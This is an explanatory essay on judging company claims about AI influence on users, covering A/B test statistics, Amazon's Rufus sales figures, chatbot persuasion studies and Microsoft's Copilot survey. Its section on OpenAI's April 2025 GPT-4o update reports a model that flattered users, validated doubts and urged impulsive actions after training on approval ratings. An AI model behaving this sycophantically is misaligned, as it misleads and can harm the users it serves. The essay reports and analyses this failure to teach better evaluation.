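# Evidentiary standards for industry claims about AI influence on user behavior

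## Two kinds of evidence about AI's influence on people

Most of the evidence on whether AI products change what people buy, click, believe or feel comes from two sources. Technology companies experiment on their own users and usually keep the data and most of the results private. Researchers at universities and public institutes run their own experiments, mostly with paid participants, and publish the results. Both groups randomly assign people to different treatments and compare the outcomes, but their experiments differ in who takes part, what the experimenters measure and how much outsiders can check.

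Regulators, journalists, reviewers and courts sometimes have to weigh a company's claims about AI's influence against published research. In April 2026, according to MarketBeat, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that changes to the company's AI advertising models had raised the conversion rate for one type of ad by more than 6%. (A conversion is the action an advertiser wants from someone who sees the ad, such as a purchase.) The same month, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a short conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Li's figure is a relative change and the petition figure is an absolute one, and the people, settings and comparison groups also differ, so the two figures don't show that the chatbot had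 three times the influence of the ads.

### How an A/B test works

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Some companies use other names for the practice, so searching their documents for "A/B test" may miss relevant experiments. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) lists "flights" at Microsoft, "bucket tests" at Yahoo and "field experiments" at Facebook.

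Suppose an online shop wants to know whether an AI shopping assistant makes customers buy more. It makes everyone who logs in during a certain fortnight eligible, which comes to 20,000 people. Software then randomly assigns 10,000 to the shop as it was (the control group) and 10,000 to the shop with the assistant (the treatment group). Because the assignment is random, the groups differ in age, income or fondness for shopping only by chance. If the shop instead compared customers who chose to use the assistant with customers who ignored it, the result would suffer from self-selection, a difference between users and non-users that existed before anyone used the assistant.

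The assistant appears only on product pages, so exposure requires opening one, and 4,000 people in each group do. The outcome is whether a customer buys anything during the fortnight. 1,000 people (10%) buy something in the control group and 1,100 (11%) in the treatment group.

The treatment effect is the difference in an outcome caused by the thing tested, compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the assistant, so the shop estimates the average effect from the difference between the groups, which is one percentage point. It can honestly report the same result in two other ways. One is lift, which is the difference as a percentage of the control group's level, in this case 10%. Companies often use lift because, as Larsen and colleagues explain, it is easier to interpret and steadier over the course of a test. Lift also looks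 bigger than the one-point difference. The other is the effect among customers who saw the assistant. If the assistant made no difference to customers who never saw it, the 100 extra buyers all came from the 4,000 who did, and the effect among them is 2.5 points.

Chance alone would make the groups differ a little, and the standard error gives the typical size of that chance error. For two proportions it is

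√(0.10 × 0.90 / 10,000 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0043,

or 0.43 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 0.15 to 1.85 points, the 95% confidence interval. If the assistant had no effect at all, a difference of a point or more in either direction would turn up about 2% of the time. That probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when it falls below 5%. With 1,000 customers in each group and the same purchase rates, the standard error would be about 1.4 points and the result would not come close to significance.

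*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers one of two AI models that suggest wording for ads. The newer model had learned from records of which ads people clicked, while the older one imitated a set of chosen examples. Over ten weeks, the click-through rate (the share of ad views that led to a click) was 6.7% higher for advertisers with the newer model, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The p-value was 0.03, and the standard error in the paper implies a 95% interval for the relative increase from a little under 1% to about 13%, so the 6.7% figure alone would probably make the result seem more precise than it is.

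### How a persuasion study works

A persuasion study is an experiment that measures how a message or conversation changes people's beliefs, intentions or choices. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults who take paid online surveys, across three experiments. Participants first rated their agreement with statements about a political issue. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a set position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations ran from two to ten turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the statements again, and the treatment effect was the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the effect was 11.76 points. A month after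 the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Those points are steps on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, so an effect of 11.76 does not mean that twelve people in a hundred changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot. In the 2026 petition experiments, the points measure the share of participants who signed, though both papers abbreviate their unit to "pp". Participants talked with an AI model about either a petition or a neutral topic, and a signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Signing rose by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

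Many persuasion studies are preregistered, which means that researchers make a public, dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they know the results. This is especially useful when the data support more than one answer, as in the 2025 study's test of whether larger AI models are more persuasive. Across all the models, persuasion rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model. Among models that AI companies had refined with their own undisclosed methods, the estimated increase was only 0.32 points, and the true figure could easily be zero. The researchers had preregistered the analysis of all the models together, so readers know they didn't choose it afterwards for its result.

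Researchers who preregister a study may still depart from the plan, or may have run private trials before writing it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that a company can test designs internally and register the one most likely to give the answer it wants.

Peer review is a separate check, in which other specialists read a manuscript before a journal publishes it and judge whether the methods support the conclusions. They can catch a poor control group or an overstated claim, but they seldom rerun the experiment or inspect the raw records, and they cannot account for facts they aren't given. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that during a preregistered study of the 2020 US election by Meta and academic researchers, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms. The study's reviewers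 and editors did not know about these measures.

### What each kind does well

In company tests, people use a product for their own reasons, and most do not know that an experiment is under way. The outcome measured is usually something they did, such as a click, a purchase or a cancelled subscription. The scale of these tests is far beyond academic budgets. According to Larsen and colleagues, the largest firms run hundreds of experiments on millions of users every day, which lets them detect effects that a study of 2,000 people would miss. Some effects are still too small to detect. In one of their worked examples, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would need 9.2 billion users in each group to detect a 0.02% change in revenue within a week.

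Persuasion studies take place in more artificial conditions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants recruited through Prolific had to spend at least 30 seconds on a page with a chatbot, a campaign video or an unrelated placebo before moving on, whereas users of a shopping site can close the window. According to the paper on the petition experiments, paying participants secured a degree of captive attention that would be hard to get elsewhere.

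In return, published studies let readers see how the questions were worded, what the control group did and which hypotheses came before the data, and other researchers can object in print. Authors also tend to disclose weak points that a press release would leave out. In one task in the first petition experiment, participants could earn money for a cause by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and the AI conversation increased the clicks. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this result loses statistical significance when they leave out one petition, about child poverty. They then repeated the petition test itself on a new sample, and the effect held.

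### A company test in a scientific journal

A company can also publish an A/B test as a peer-reviewed paper. The best-known case is *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer of Facebook with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people. For some users, it left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, some that contained negative words. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

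When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. That is about a fiftieth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ), yet the p-value was below 0.001. With around 155,000 people in each group, even a minute effect can be statistically significant, and significance doesn't show whether the effect matters.

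The public argument was mostly about consent. The paper stated that users gave informed consent when they accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Within weeks of publication, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, defended the decision to publish in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He noted that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy that protects research subjects, but wrote that he was still concerned that Facebook's practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The paper declared no conflict of interest, although its lead author worked for Facebook.

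Scholars disagree about whether the experiment was ethical. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites one writer who found it morally acceptable and wanted more like it, and another who opposed that view. Some of the unease may be about experiments in general. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes an "A/B illusion", in which people object to a randomized comparison of two policies even though they would accept either one for everybody. The ethical dispute affects who can check the estimate, though not whether it is right. An academic team that must obtain consent cannot repeat an experiment that was run without it.

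### Where company evidence appears

Company evidence reaches the public in four main settings, and the company's interest differs from one to the next.

Companies benefit from reporting large effects in advertising and statements to investors. Li's 6% is this kind of claim, and so is a lift of more than 2% in Instagram conversions from a new ad-ranking model, a figure for the third quarter of 2025 that PPC Land's *Meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* attributes to "testing". A lift reported this way comes without a baseline rate, a number of users or a standard error. Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) opens with the usual warning that forward-looking statements may prove wrong, but a conversion rate for a finished quarter is a claim about the past, so readers can fairly ask for the experiment behind it. In advertising, the law may also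 require substantiation, the evidence an advertiser must hold before making a factual claim.

Safety statements describe how a company tested a product for harmful effects, such as manipulation, and often appear in a document released with a new model. In these tests, the company hopes to find a small effect. The same company can therefore have reason to tell advertisers that its influence on people is considerable and regulators that it is slight.

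Research papers, such as the two from Meta and Facebook above, give far more detail. But company employees often write them, and the company can choose which experiments to publish, so selective reporting (publishing only some results, based on what they show) is still possible.

Leaked and court documents were mostly written for colleagues, and they can contain results that never reached a press release. There are many such results, since Larsen and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of the ideas companies test bring no meaningful improvement. These documents have their own biases, because a leaker or lawyer chooses which ones to disclose, and an internal team may have wanted its project to look good.

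In all four settings, a result that runs against the company's interest needs less discounting for motive, because a company that skewed its methods or withheld findings would have done so to make the results look better for itself. The relevant interest is the one the company had when it made the statement. If a consumer agency later cites Li's 6% as proof that Meta's ads manipulate buyers, the figure will hurt Meta, but it will still need discounting because Li gave it to investors, who wanted it to be high.

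The rule covers only motive. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, internal research at Meta found that material close to eating-disorder content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Meta had no reason to exaggerate that. But nobody assigned the teenagers to groups at random, and those who already felt bad about their bodies may have sought out such posts, so we cannot conclude from the gap alone that the feed caused their problems.

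## Finding out who was tested and what was compared

A company usually describes the effect of an AI product in a single sentence, which leaves out much of what a reader needs in order to check it. One way to find the gaps is to rewrite the sentence as a testable statement with six parts:

1. the population, or whose behavior the company measured
2. the treatment, or what one group received or did
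3. the comparison, or what the other group received or did instead
4. the outcome
5. the time window in which the company counted that outcome
6. the size of the difference, with its unit and the comparison group's level

Jiang and colleagues report all six parts for their test of Meta's ad-writing models, so someone who doubts the result knows exactly what to dispute. Most company claims omit some parts, and writing "unknown" for those is safer than assuming the most natural reading.

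### Amazon's claims for Rufus

Rufus is a chatbot in Amazon's app and website that answers questions about products and recommends some to buy. Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors in October 2025 that customers using Rufus during a shopping trip were "60% more likely to complete a purchase" (Amazon, *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). He also said Rufus was on track to deliver over $10 billion in "incremental annualized sales", meaning the yearly rate of sales that Amazon would not have made without it.

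Amazon has since updated its figures. In February 2026, PPC Land reported that the company put incremental sales at nearly $12 billion and said more than 300 million customers had used Rufus in 2025. Modern Retail (2026) was still repeating the 60% figure in April. In May, Amazon renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, reported the current figures from the company's October 2026 investor call: more than 400 million customers had used the assistant in the past year, interactions had grown 570%, and US users spent 50% more per order than non-users. February's figure for incremental sales appears to be the latest.

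| Part | Purchases (October 2025) | Incremental sales (February 2026) | Order size (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Customers on a shopping trip; countries and dates unknown | Unknown | US customers |
| Treatment | Using Rufus during the trip | Rufus, but unclear whether its use or its availability | Using the assistant, at an unknown time |
| Comparison | Probably customers who did not use it | An estimate of sales without Rufus; method unknown | US customers who do not use it |
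| Outcome | Completing a purchase | Sales | Spending per order |
| Time window | The same trip | A yearly rate; underlying period unknown | Unknown |
| Size | 60% higher; baseline unknown | Nearly $12 billion | 50% higher; baseline unknown |

Jassy did not say what the 60% was relative to. Amazon repeats the claim on its website and specifies that the purchase happens "during that shopping trip", but names no comparison group. Smith (2025), in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*, interpreted the claim as comparing Rufus users with customers who don't use it. That is probably right, though Amazon could also have compared trips by the same customers with and without Rufus. That would at least remove fixed differences between customers, such as income.

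"Using Rufus" could also refer to several different activities. According to Amazon, customers can tell the assistant to reorder their usual coffee, or to buy a pair of headphones automatically when the price drops far enough. These customers have already decided to buy and are using the assistant to place the order. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) mentions other uses that have little to do with choosing a product, such as asking about charges and refunds or changing delivery instructions. The meaning of the 60% figure depends on which of these uses Amazon counted.

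Amazon released the annualized figure of nearly $12 billion with its holiday-quarter results. A company can annualize by multiplying a quarter's sales by four. If Amazon did that with the holiday quarter, it applied the pace of the busiest season to the whole year.

### How the gap can arise with no effect

A gap between users and non-users can come entirely from self-selection. In a made-up example, an online shop gets 1,000 visits, and its assistant has no effect on anyone. In 200 of the visits, the customer arrives ready to buy, and 40% of these customers do. The other 800 visits are by browsers, 10% of whom buy. Ready buyers have specific questions, so 40% of them open the assistant, compared with 12.5% of browsers.

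| | Visits | Purchases | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready buyers who open the assistant | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Browsers who open the assistant | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All who open it | 180 | 42 | 23.3% |
| Ready buyers who do not | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Browsers who do not | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| All who do not | 820 | 118 | 14.4% |

Dividing 23.3% by 14.4% gives 1.62, so the shop could truthfully announce that customers who use its assistant are 62% more likely to buy. But it would still make 160 sales without the assistant. Within each type of customer, users and non-users buy at the same rate. The gap appears only because ready buyers make up 44% of users and 15% of non-users.

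Even an assistant that reduces purchases can produce such a gap. Suppose that half of the ready buyers open the assistant, and that it annoys users enough to cut each one's chance of buying by a tenth. Then 22.5% of users buy, compared with 13.75% of non-users, a ratio of 1.64.

Amazon's newer claim about order size has the same problem. People may be more likely to consult an assistant about a television than about batteries, so its users could spend 50% more per order than other customers even if the assistant had no influence. This would happen if expensive orders averaged $100 and routine ones $25, and expensive orders made up two-thirds of users' orders but one-third of everyone else's. Users would then average $75 an order and others $50.

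These examples show what could happen, and some outside evidence suggests that people who are already set on buying do use Rufus more. *From Scroll to Sold* (Simpson, 2026) reports on 60,000 US Amazon shoppers tracked by the data company Sensor Tower over the 2025–2026 sales season. Those who interacted with Rufus were 2.74 times as likely to buy. Simpson attributes this to existing intent and concludes that Rufus "doesn't create demand; it reveals it". One sign of this is that during Amazon's Big Spring Sale, when many people were browsing for deals, even heavy Rufus users used it less and purchase rates fell.

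Sensor Tower also compared users with non-users, so its data cannot show that intent explains the whole gap. The company sells shopping data to brands, and it doesn't say how it chose its "dedicated" shoppers. Elsewhere in the article, Simpson says sessions with Rufus led to a purchase roughly twice as often as other sessions, so the ratio seems to depend on what one counts. Purchase rates also rose with the amount of interaction, but this may be because customers who are closer to buying ask more questions, rather than because the assistant works.

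### Downstream impact and the $10 billion

The incremental sales figure comes from a different calculation. Smith links it to "downstream impact", Amazon's internal measure of how much additional spending a product or feature brings in across its marketplace. For Rufus, the company tracks purchases that result from interactions with the chatbot, using a seven-day rolling attribution model to include delayed purchases. If a customer asks Rufus about coffee machines on Monday and buys one on Saturday, that purchase could count.

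Attribution is a rule for assigning credit for a sale. To learn whether Rufus caused the sale, Amazon would also have to estimate what the customer would have bought without it, and the choice of method can change the answer a great deal. In the invented shop, 42 purchases involved the assistant, so a rule that credited it with all of them would give it 26% of sales. A more careful analyst might subtract the purchases that those 180 visits would have produced at the non-users' rate, which is about 26, and credit the assistant with the other 16, even though it actually produced no extra sales. A longer attribution window would count more purchases by people who would have come back anyway.

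Neither Jassy's prepared remarks nor Smith's article explains how Amazon makes this subtraction. Smith also cites a Business Insider report on internal planning documents, which projected that Rufus would indirectly contribute over $700 million in operating profit in 2025. Publicity is a less likely motive in internal documents, but the figure was a forecast and may have relied on the same measure.

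Amazon has had trouble with downstream impact before. A team of economists developed the measure in 2011 to value a product by what customers spend at Amazon after buying it, according to *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Kanebridge News. It worked well for the Kindle, whose owners go on to buy ebooks, but people familiar with the business said it didn't work for Echo smart speakers. In pitches to senior management, the devices team used the top of a range of estimates. Two teams could also count the same money. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Amazon Prime, both could claim part of the subscription. Jassy often asked managers to show a path to profit without the measure. This doesn't prove that the Rufus figure is wrong, but it gives outsiders reason to ask whether $10 billion is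 a middle estimate or a high one, and whether other Amazon features claim some of the same sales.

### Whether Amazon ran a randomized comparison

The best evidence would come from a holdout, a group of users from whom a company withholds a feature to measure its effect. Neither Jassy's prepared remarks nor Amazon's web page on the assistant mentions one, but Amazon may still have run such a test. It had the opportunity, because it first released Rufus to "a small subset of customers" and, according to PPC Land, did not release it to all US customers until July 2024, five months later. If Amazon chose the first group at random, comparing everyone in it with everyone who did not yet have Rufus would give a fair estimate of the early version's effect. The comparison would be biased if Amazon chose frequent shoppers instead.

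Amazon is also large enough to detect an effect of the size it claims. Its two retail segments took in $147.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $589 billion a year at that rate, and the claimed $10 billion is roughly 1.7% of that. The comparison is loose because Amazon's revenue includes only its fees on goods from outside sellers, while "sales" may include the full price. The number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. In Larsen and colleagues' example, detecting a 0.02% change takes 9.2 billion users per group. If spending varied as much as in that example, detecting a 1.7% change would take about 1.3 million per group. Amazon could withhold the assistant from that many people and still offer it to nearly everyone.

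Without randomization, a company can try to adjust for the differences between users and non-users. *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (More, Kotwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon estimates the value of customer actions, such as joining a program, when it cannot run an A/B test. The paper doesn't mention Rufus, but it is rare evidence of how well such adjustments work at Amazon.

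The traditional method groups customers by how likely they were to take the action. Within each group, it uses the spending of customers who did not act to estimate what those who did would have spent otherwise, and treats the difference as the effect. The newer method predicts both spending and participation from around 2,000 customer characteristics. It then checks whether customers who took the action when the model had not predicted it also spent more than predicted.

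The researchers tested both methods with a placebo. They took customers who had performed an action and repeated the analysis as though the customers had performed it a year earlier. An imaginary event cannot change spending, so a method free of self-selection should give an estimate near zero. For nine actions, the newer method gave false effects of between 22 and 603 in the paper's units of spending. Its estimates for ten actions on their real dates ranged from 19 to 299. Amazon disguised the names of the actions, so readers cannot match the two lists, but the false effects were clearly not small. On average, they were only about 2% smaller than the older method's.

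The confidence intervals cover chance error but not self-selection, which would remain even with a hundred times as many customers. This is true even of intervals that look precise, such as the 220 to 250 that More and colleagues report around an estimated effect of 235 for one action. Rufus may well increase sales, but unless Amazon shows a randomized comparison, the 60% figure is almost no evidence of how much Rufus changes what people buy, and the incremental sales figure is an estimate of unknown quality.

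### What to ask about an A/B test

When a company does say that it ran an A/B test, a reader still needs to know who was in it. Random assignment makes two groups comparable, but it does not make them typical of anyone else, and later decisions can undo it. The company should be able to answer these questions:

- How many people were in each group, and what split did the company plan?
- Who was eligible? A test on people who had already chosen to try a chatbot may say little about those who never have.
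- In which countries did it run?
- What were the dates? An assistant that helps people find gifts in December may do less in February.
- Whom did the company exclude, and did it do so before or after assignment? Removing automated traffic is normal, but removing people for something the treatment may have caused, such as leaving the site early, can make the groups differ.
- How long did each person spend in the test? In a four-week test that admits new users every day, some people contribute four weeks of behavior and others a single afternoon.
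- Does the result cover everyone assigned, or only those who used the feature?

The last answer can change a result more than any other. Suppose 5% of customers use a new feature and it raises their purchases by 10%. If users and non-users would otherwise buy at the same rate, purchases across all customers rise by only 0.5% (5% of 10%). Both figures are correct, but a headline is more likely to report the 10%, and a reader who applies it to the company's total sales will overstate the effect twentyfold.

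The simple multiplication works only if users and non-users would normally buy at the same rate. In general, the overall lift is the lift among users multiplied by their share of the purchases that everyone would have made anyway. If the 5% normally buy twice as often as everyone else, they account for about 9.5% of purchases, so a 10% lift among them is an overall lift of about 0.95%.

Companies have a good reason to look at the smaller group, because detecting an effect one-twentieth the size takes about 400 times as many people. But they need to find the matching people in the control group. The shop in the earlier example could do this because exposure to its assistant depended on opening a product page, and the shop could see who opened one in both groups. When exposure depends on choosing to start a conversation, there is no such record for the control group, because nobody in it had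 a chatbot to open.

A company that compares only the people who used the feature with the whole control group brings self-selection back into a randomized experiment. In the invented example above, suppose the shop randomly offers the useless assistant to half of its visitors. Those who open it buy 23.3% of the time, compared with 16% for the control group, which looks like a 46% lift. The correct comparison, called an intention-to-treat analysis, is between everyone offered the assistant and everyone not offered it. Both groups buy 16% of the time.

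### Unequal groups

Some faults can spoil an A/B test even if the company compares the right people. The easiest to check for is sample ratio mismatch, a difference between the planned split and the actual one that is too large to be chance. Say a company plans to divide a million users evenly and ends up with 502,000 in one group and 498,000 in the other. The difference looks trivial. To test it, subtract the expected count from the actual count in each group, square the result, divide by the expected count and add the two together:

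2,000² / 500,000 + 2,000² / 500,000 = 16

This sum is the chi-square statistic. For two groups, a value of 16 has a p-value of about 0.00006, so a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 16,000 tries. There is almost certainly an error in the assignment or the records.

One possible cause is that the new version loads slowly on old phones, and some people leave before the software records them. If the smaller group lost 4,000 people this way, and none of them would have bought anything, a true purchase rate of 10% would appear as 10.08%. The assistant would seem to produce a 0.8% lift, larger than the 0.5% in the dilution example, even if it had no effect. The chi-square test doesn't identify the cause or measure the size of the error, and groups of equal size can still differ in other ways. But anyone can run it in a minute with the two counts and the planned split,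 so companies have little excuse for not reporting those numbers.

### Early stopping and novelty

A 5% threshold for statistical significance is based on a single analysis, at a time fixed in advance. Suppose a shop's assistant has no effect, but the shop checks the results every evening for a fortnight and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5%. It has fourteen chances to mistake random variation for an effect, and its risk of announcing a false effect rises from 5% to roughly 20%. Extending a disappointing test until the result becomes significant has similar consequences. Some statistical methods allow for repeated checks, so looking early is not a fault in itself. In addition to the p-value, the reader needs to know when the company planned to stop, how often it looked and whether its calculation took this into account.

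Stopping early also gives more weight to the first days, when people may try a feature only because it is new. The shop's one-point gain over a fortnight could be an average of two points in the first week and none in the second. In that case, multiplying the fortnight's gain by 26 would produce a large yearly figure for an effect that had already disappeared. A short test can also understate an effect, because people may need time to learn what an assistant is good for. Results by week, or by how long each person has had the feature, would help separate these cases.

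### Spillover between users

The usual analysis also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. When it does, the control group no longer shows what would happen without the product. Suppose the shop has limited stock, and its assistant helps customers find popular items before they sell out. The treatment group makes 1,100 purchases and the control group 1,000, but without the assistant each group would have made 1,050. The shop measures a lift of 10%, but its total sales have not changed, because the treatment group's 50 extra purchases are ones the control group would otherwise have made.

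On a social network, spillover can hide an effect. If an AI tool leads people to write more posts, their friends in the control group will see those posts and may write more themselves, which narrows the gap between the groups.

A company can reduce the problem by assigning whole cities or groups of friends together, so outsiders should ask what it randomized, such as people, devices, visits, advertisers or regions. The choice also affects the standard error, because a million users in ten randomized cities may provide little more information than ten independent comparisons.

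### Ad tests that reach different people

Advertising platforms offer A/B tests in which an advertiser runs two versions of an ad and compares the responses. The platform may divide the eligible audience at random, but within each half, its delivery system is more likely to show the ad to people who are predicted to respond to that version. The two versions can therefore reach different kinds of people.

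In a hypothetical ad system, frequent clickers click on 4% of the ads they see and everyone else clicks on 1%, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If the system gives frequent clickers 70% of the views of an AI-written ad and 30% of the views of a human-written one, the click-through rates will be 3.1% and 1.9%. The AI-written ad appears to do 63% better, even though nobody would have responded differently to the other version. The arithmetic is the same as in the shopping example, except that an algorithm does the selecting.

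Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery and document it in an online ad experiment. They show that it can distort or even reverse the measured difference between two ads. They also argue that platforms have little incentive to let advertisers separate the effect of an ad's content from that of targeting. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), a team that included Meta employees, examined many of Meta's own tests in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. They found no meaningful imbalance between the groups when Meta compared people eligible to see an ad with a holdout, but the audiences did differ in tests of one ad against another. They describe this difference as intentional, because an advertiser may want to know how each ad will perform with its usual targeting.

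That is a reasonable thing for an advertiser to want. But a company that cites such a test as evidence that AI-written ads are more persuasive is making a claim about wording, and the test doesn't separate the effect of wording from the effect of audience. The trial reported by Jiang and colleagues may have a milder version of this problem. Meta randomized advertisers, so the comparison between them is fair, but its system still chose who saw each ad. The 6.7% increase in the click-through rate could come partly from better text and partly from showing the ads to different people.

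## Checking whether the measure supports the claim

A company can run a fair comparison and then describe the result as something it didn't measure. In the 2014 News Feed experiment, the researchers counted positive and negative words in people's posts, but the paper's title called the result "emotional contagion". People can write more cheerful posts without feeling more cheerful, so a claim about their feelings needs evidence beyond the word counts.

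Companies often take such steps because the outcome people care about is slow or expensive to measure. Instead, they use a proxy metric, an easier-to-measure quantity that stands in for that outcome. The table lists common measures, starting with those furthest from the user's own interest.

| Measure | How it could rise without making the user better off |
|---|---|
| Clicks | A headline misleads people, or a button gets in their way |
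| Time spent | The task takes longer, or people find it hard to stop |
| Return visits | People come back out of habit, or because the last answer didn't work |
| Ratings | An answer pleases people who can't tell that it is wrong |
| Purchases | People buy things they later regret |
| Stated beliefs | People change their minds because of false information |
| Later behavior | People act on bad advice |
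| Well-being | People report feeling better for reasons unrelated to the product |

The order is rough, and the size of the gap depends on the claim. If Meta says a new model writes ads that get more clicks, clicks are the outcome, so there is no gap. If a shop says its assistant helps people choose well, even purchases are a proxy, and the share of goods customers return would be more informative.

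### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, gives the fullest explanation of how the update passed the company's tests.

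In one stage of training, a model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

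Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new version on sets of test prompts, checked it for safety and had experienced staff talk with it. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The new version generally did well on the test prompts, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked it. Some staff testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the update.

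The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail.

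In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), four employees said that users in the test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If so, the company had a more specific warning than a vague feeling.

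The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. If that version was the control in the A/B test, which seems likely, the test could only show which of two sycophantic models people preferred.

The episode shows that a sound comparison can mislead if it uses the wrong measure. OpenAI may well have been right that users liked the update, and a larger test would only have measured that preference more precisely. Ratings were an especially weak measure here because OpenAI had also used them in training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will probably do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are better.

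The case is a single failure that became public because users complained, so it does not show that A/B tests usually mislead. Training, not the A/B test, made the model sycophantic, and the test failed to detect the problem. OpenAI gave no group sizes, dates or effect sizes, so outsiders cannot check whether the comparison was sound or how much users preferred the update.

### What OpenAI changed in its testing

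OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavioral problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before release. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on responses to a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). It also reports that in early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell from these percentages how common sycophancy was before or after.

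OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If similar scoring produced the test results, they could overstate the improvement for the same reason the thumbs-up ratings did. The scores also measure what the model writes rather than its effect on readers.

OpenAI has since widened its tests. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer method that uses realistic conversations to preview how a model will behave before it is released. This could catch a fault like sycophancy if someone has thought to look for it.

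### Perceived productivity and Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft advertised Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, with the claim that 67% of users "say they are more productive" after 6 weeks, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after longer use. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, reviewed the claim on its own initiative.

The evidence in the National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) was a survey of 885 people who used Copilot at work. They had used it for three to six weeks, seven to ten weeks or longer, and rated their agreement with statements about its benefits on a five-point scale. The survey did produce the ad's three percentages, but the reviewers found that it measured perceived productivity, while the ad made an objective claim by giving exact percentages and time periods. They did not think the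 word "say" was enough to change that. They also noted that people know Copilot is supposed to make them productive, which may bias their answers.

Microsoft argued that users have to perceive a benefit in order to use the tool and gain from it. This is a fair reason to measure perception, but people can feel faster without being faster. The division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft said it disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing but would follow the recommendations. (The legal standard for such claims comes up later.)

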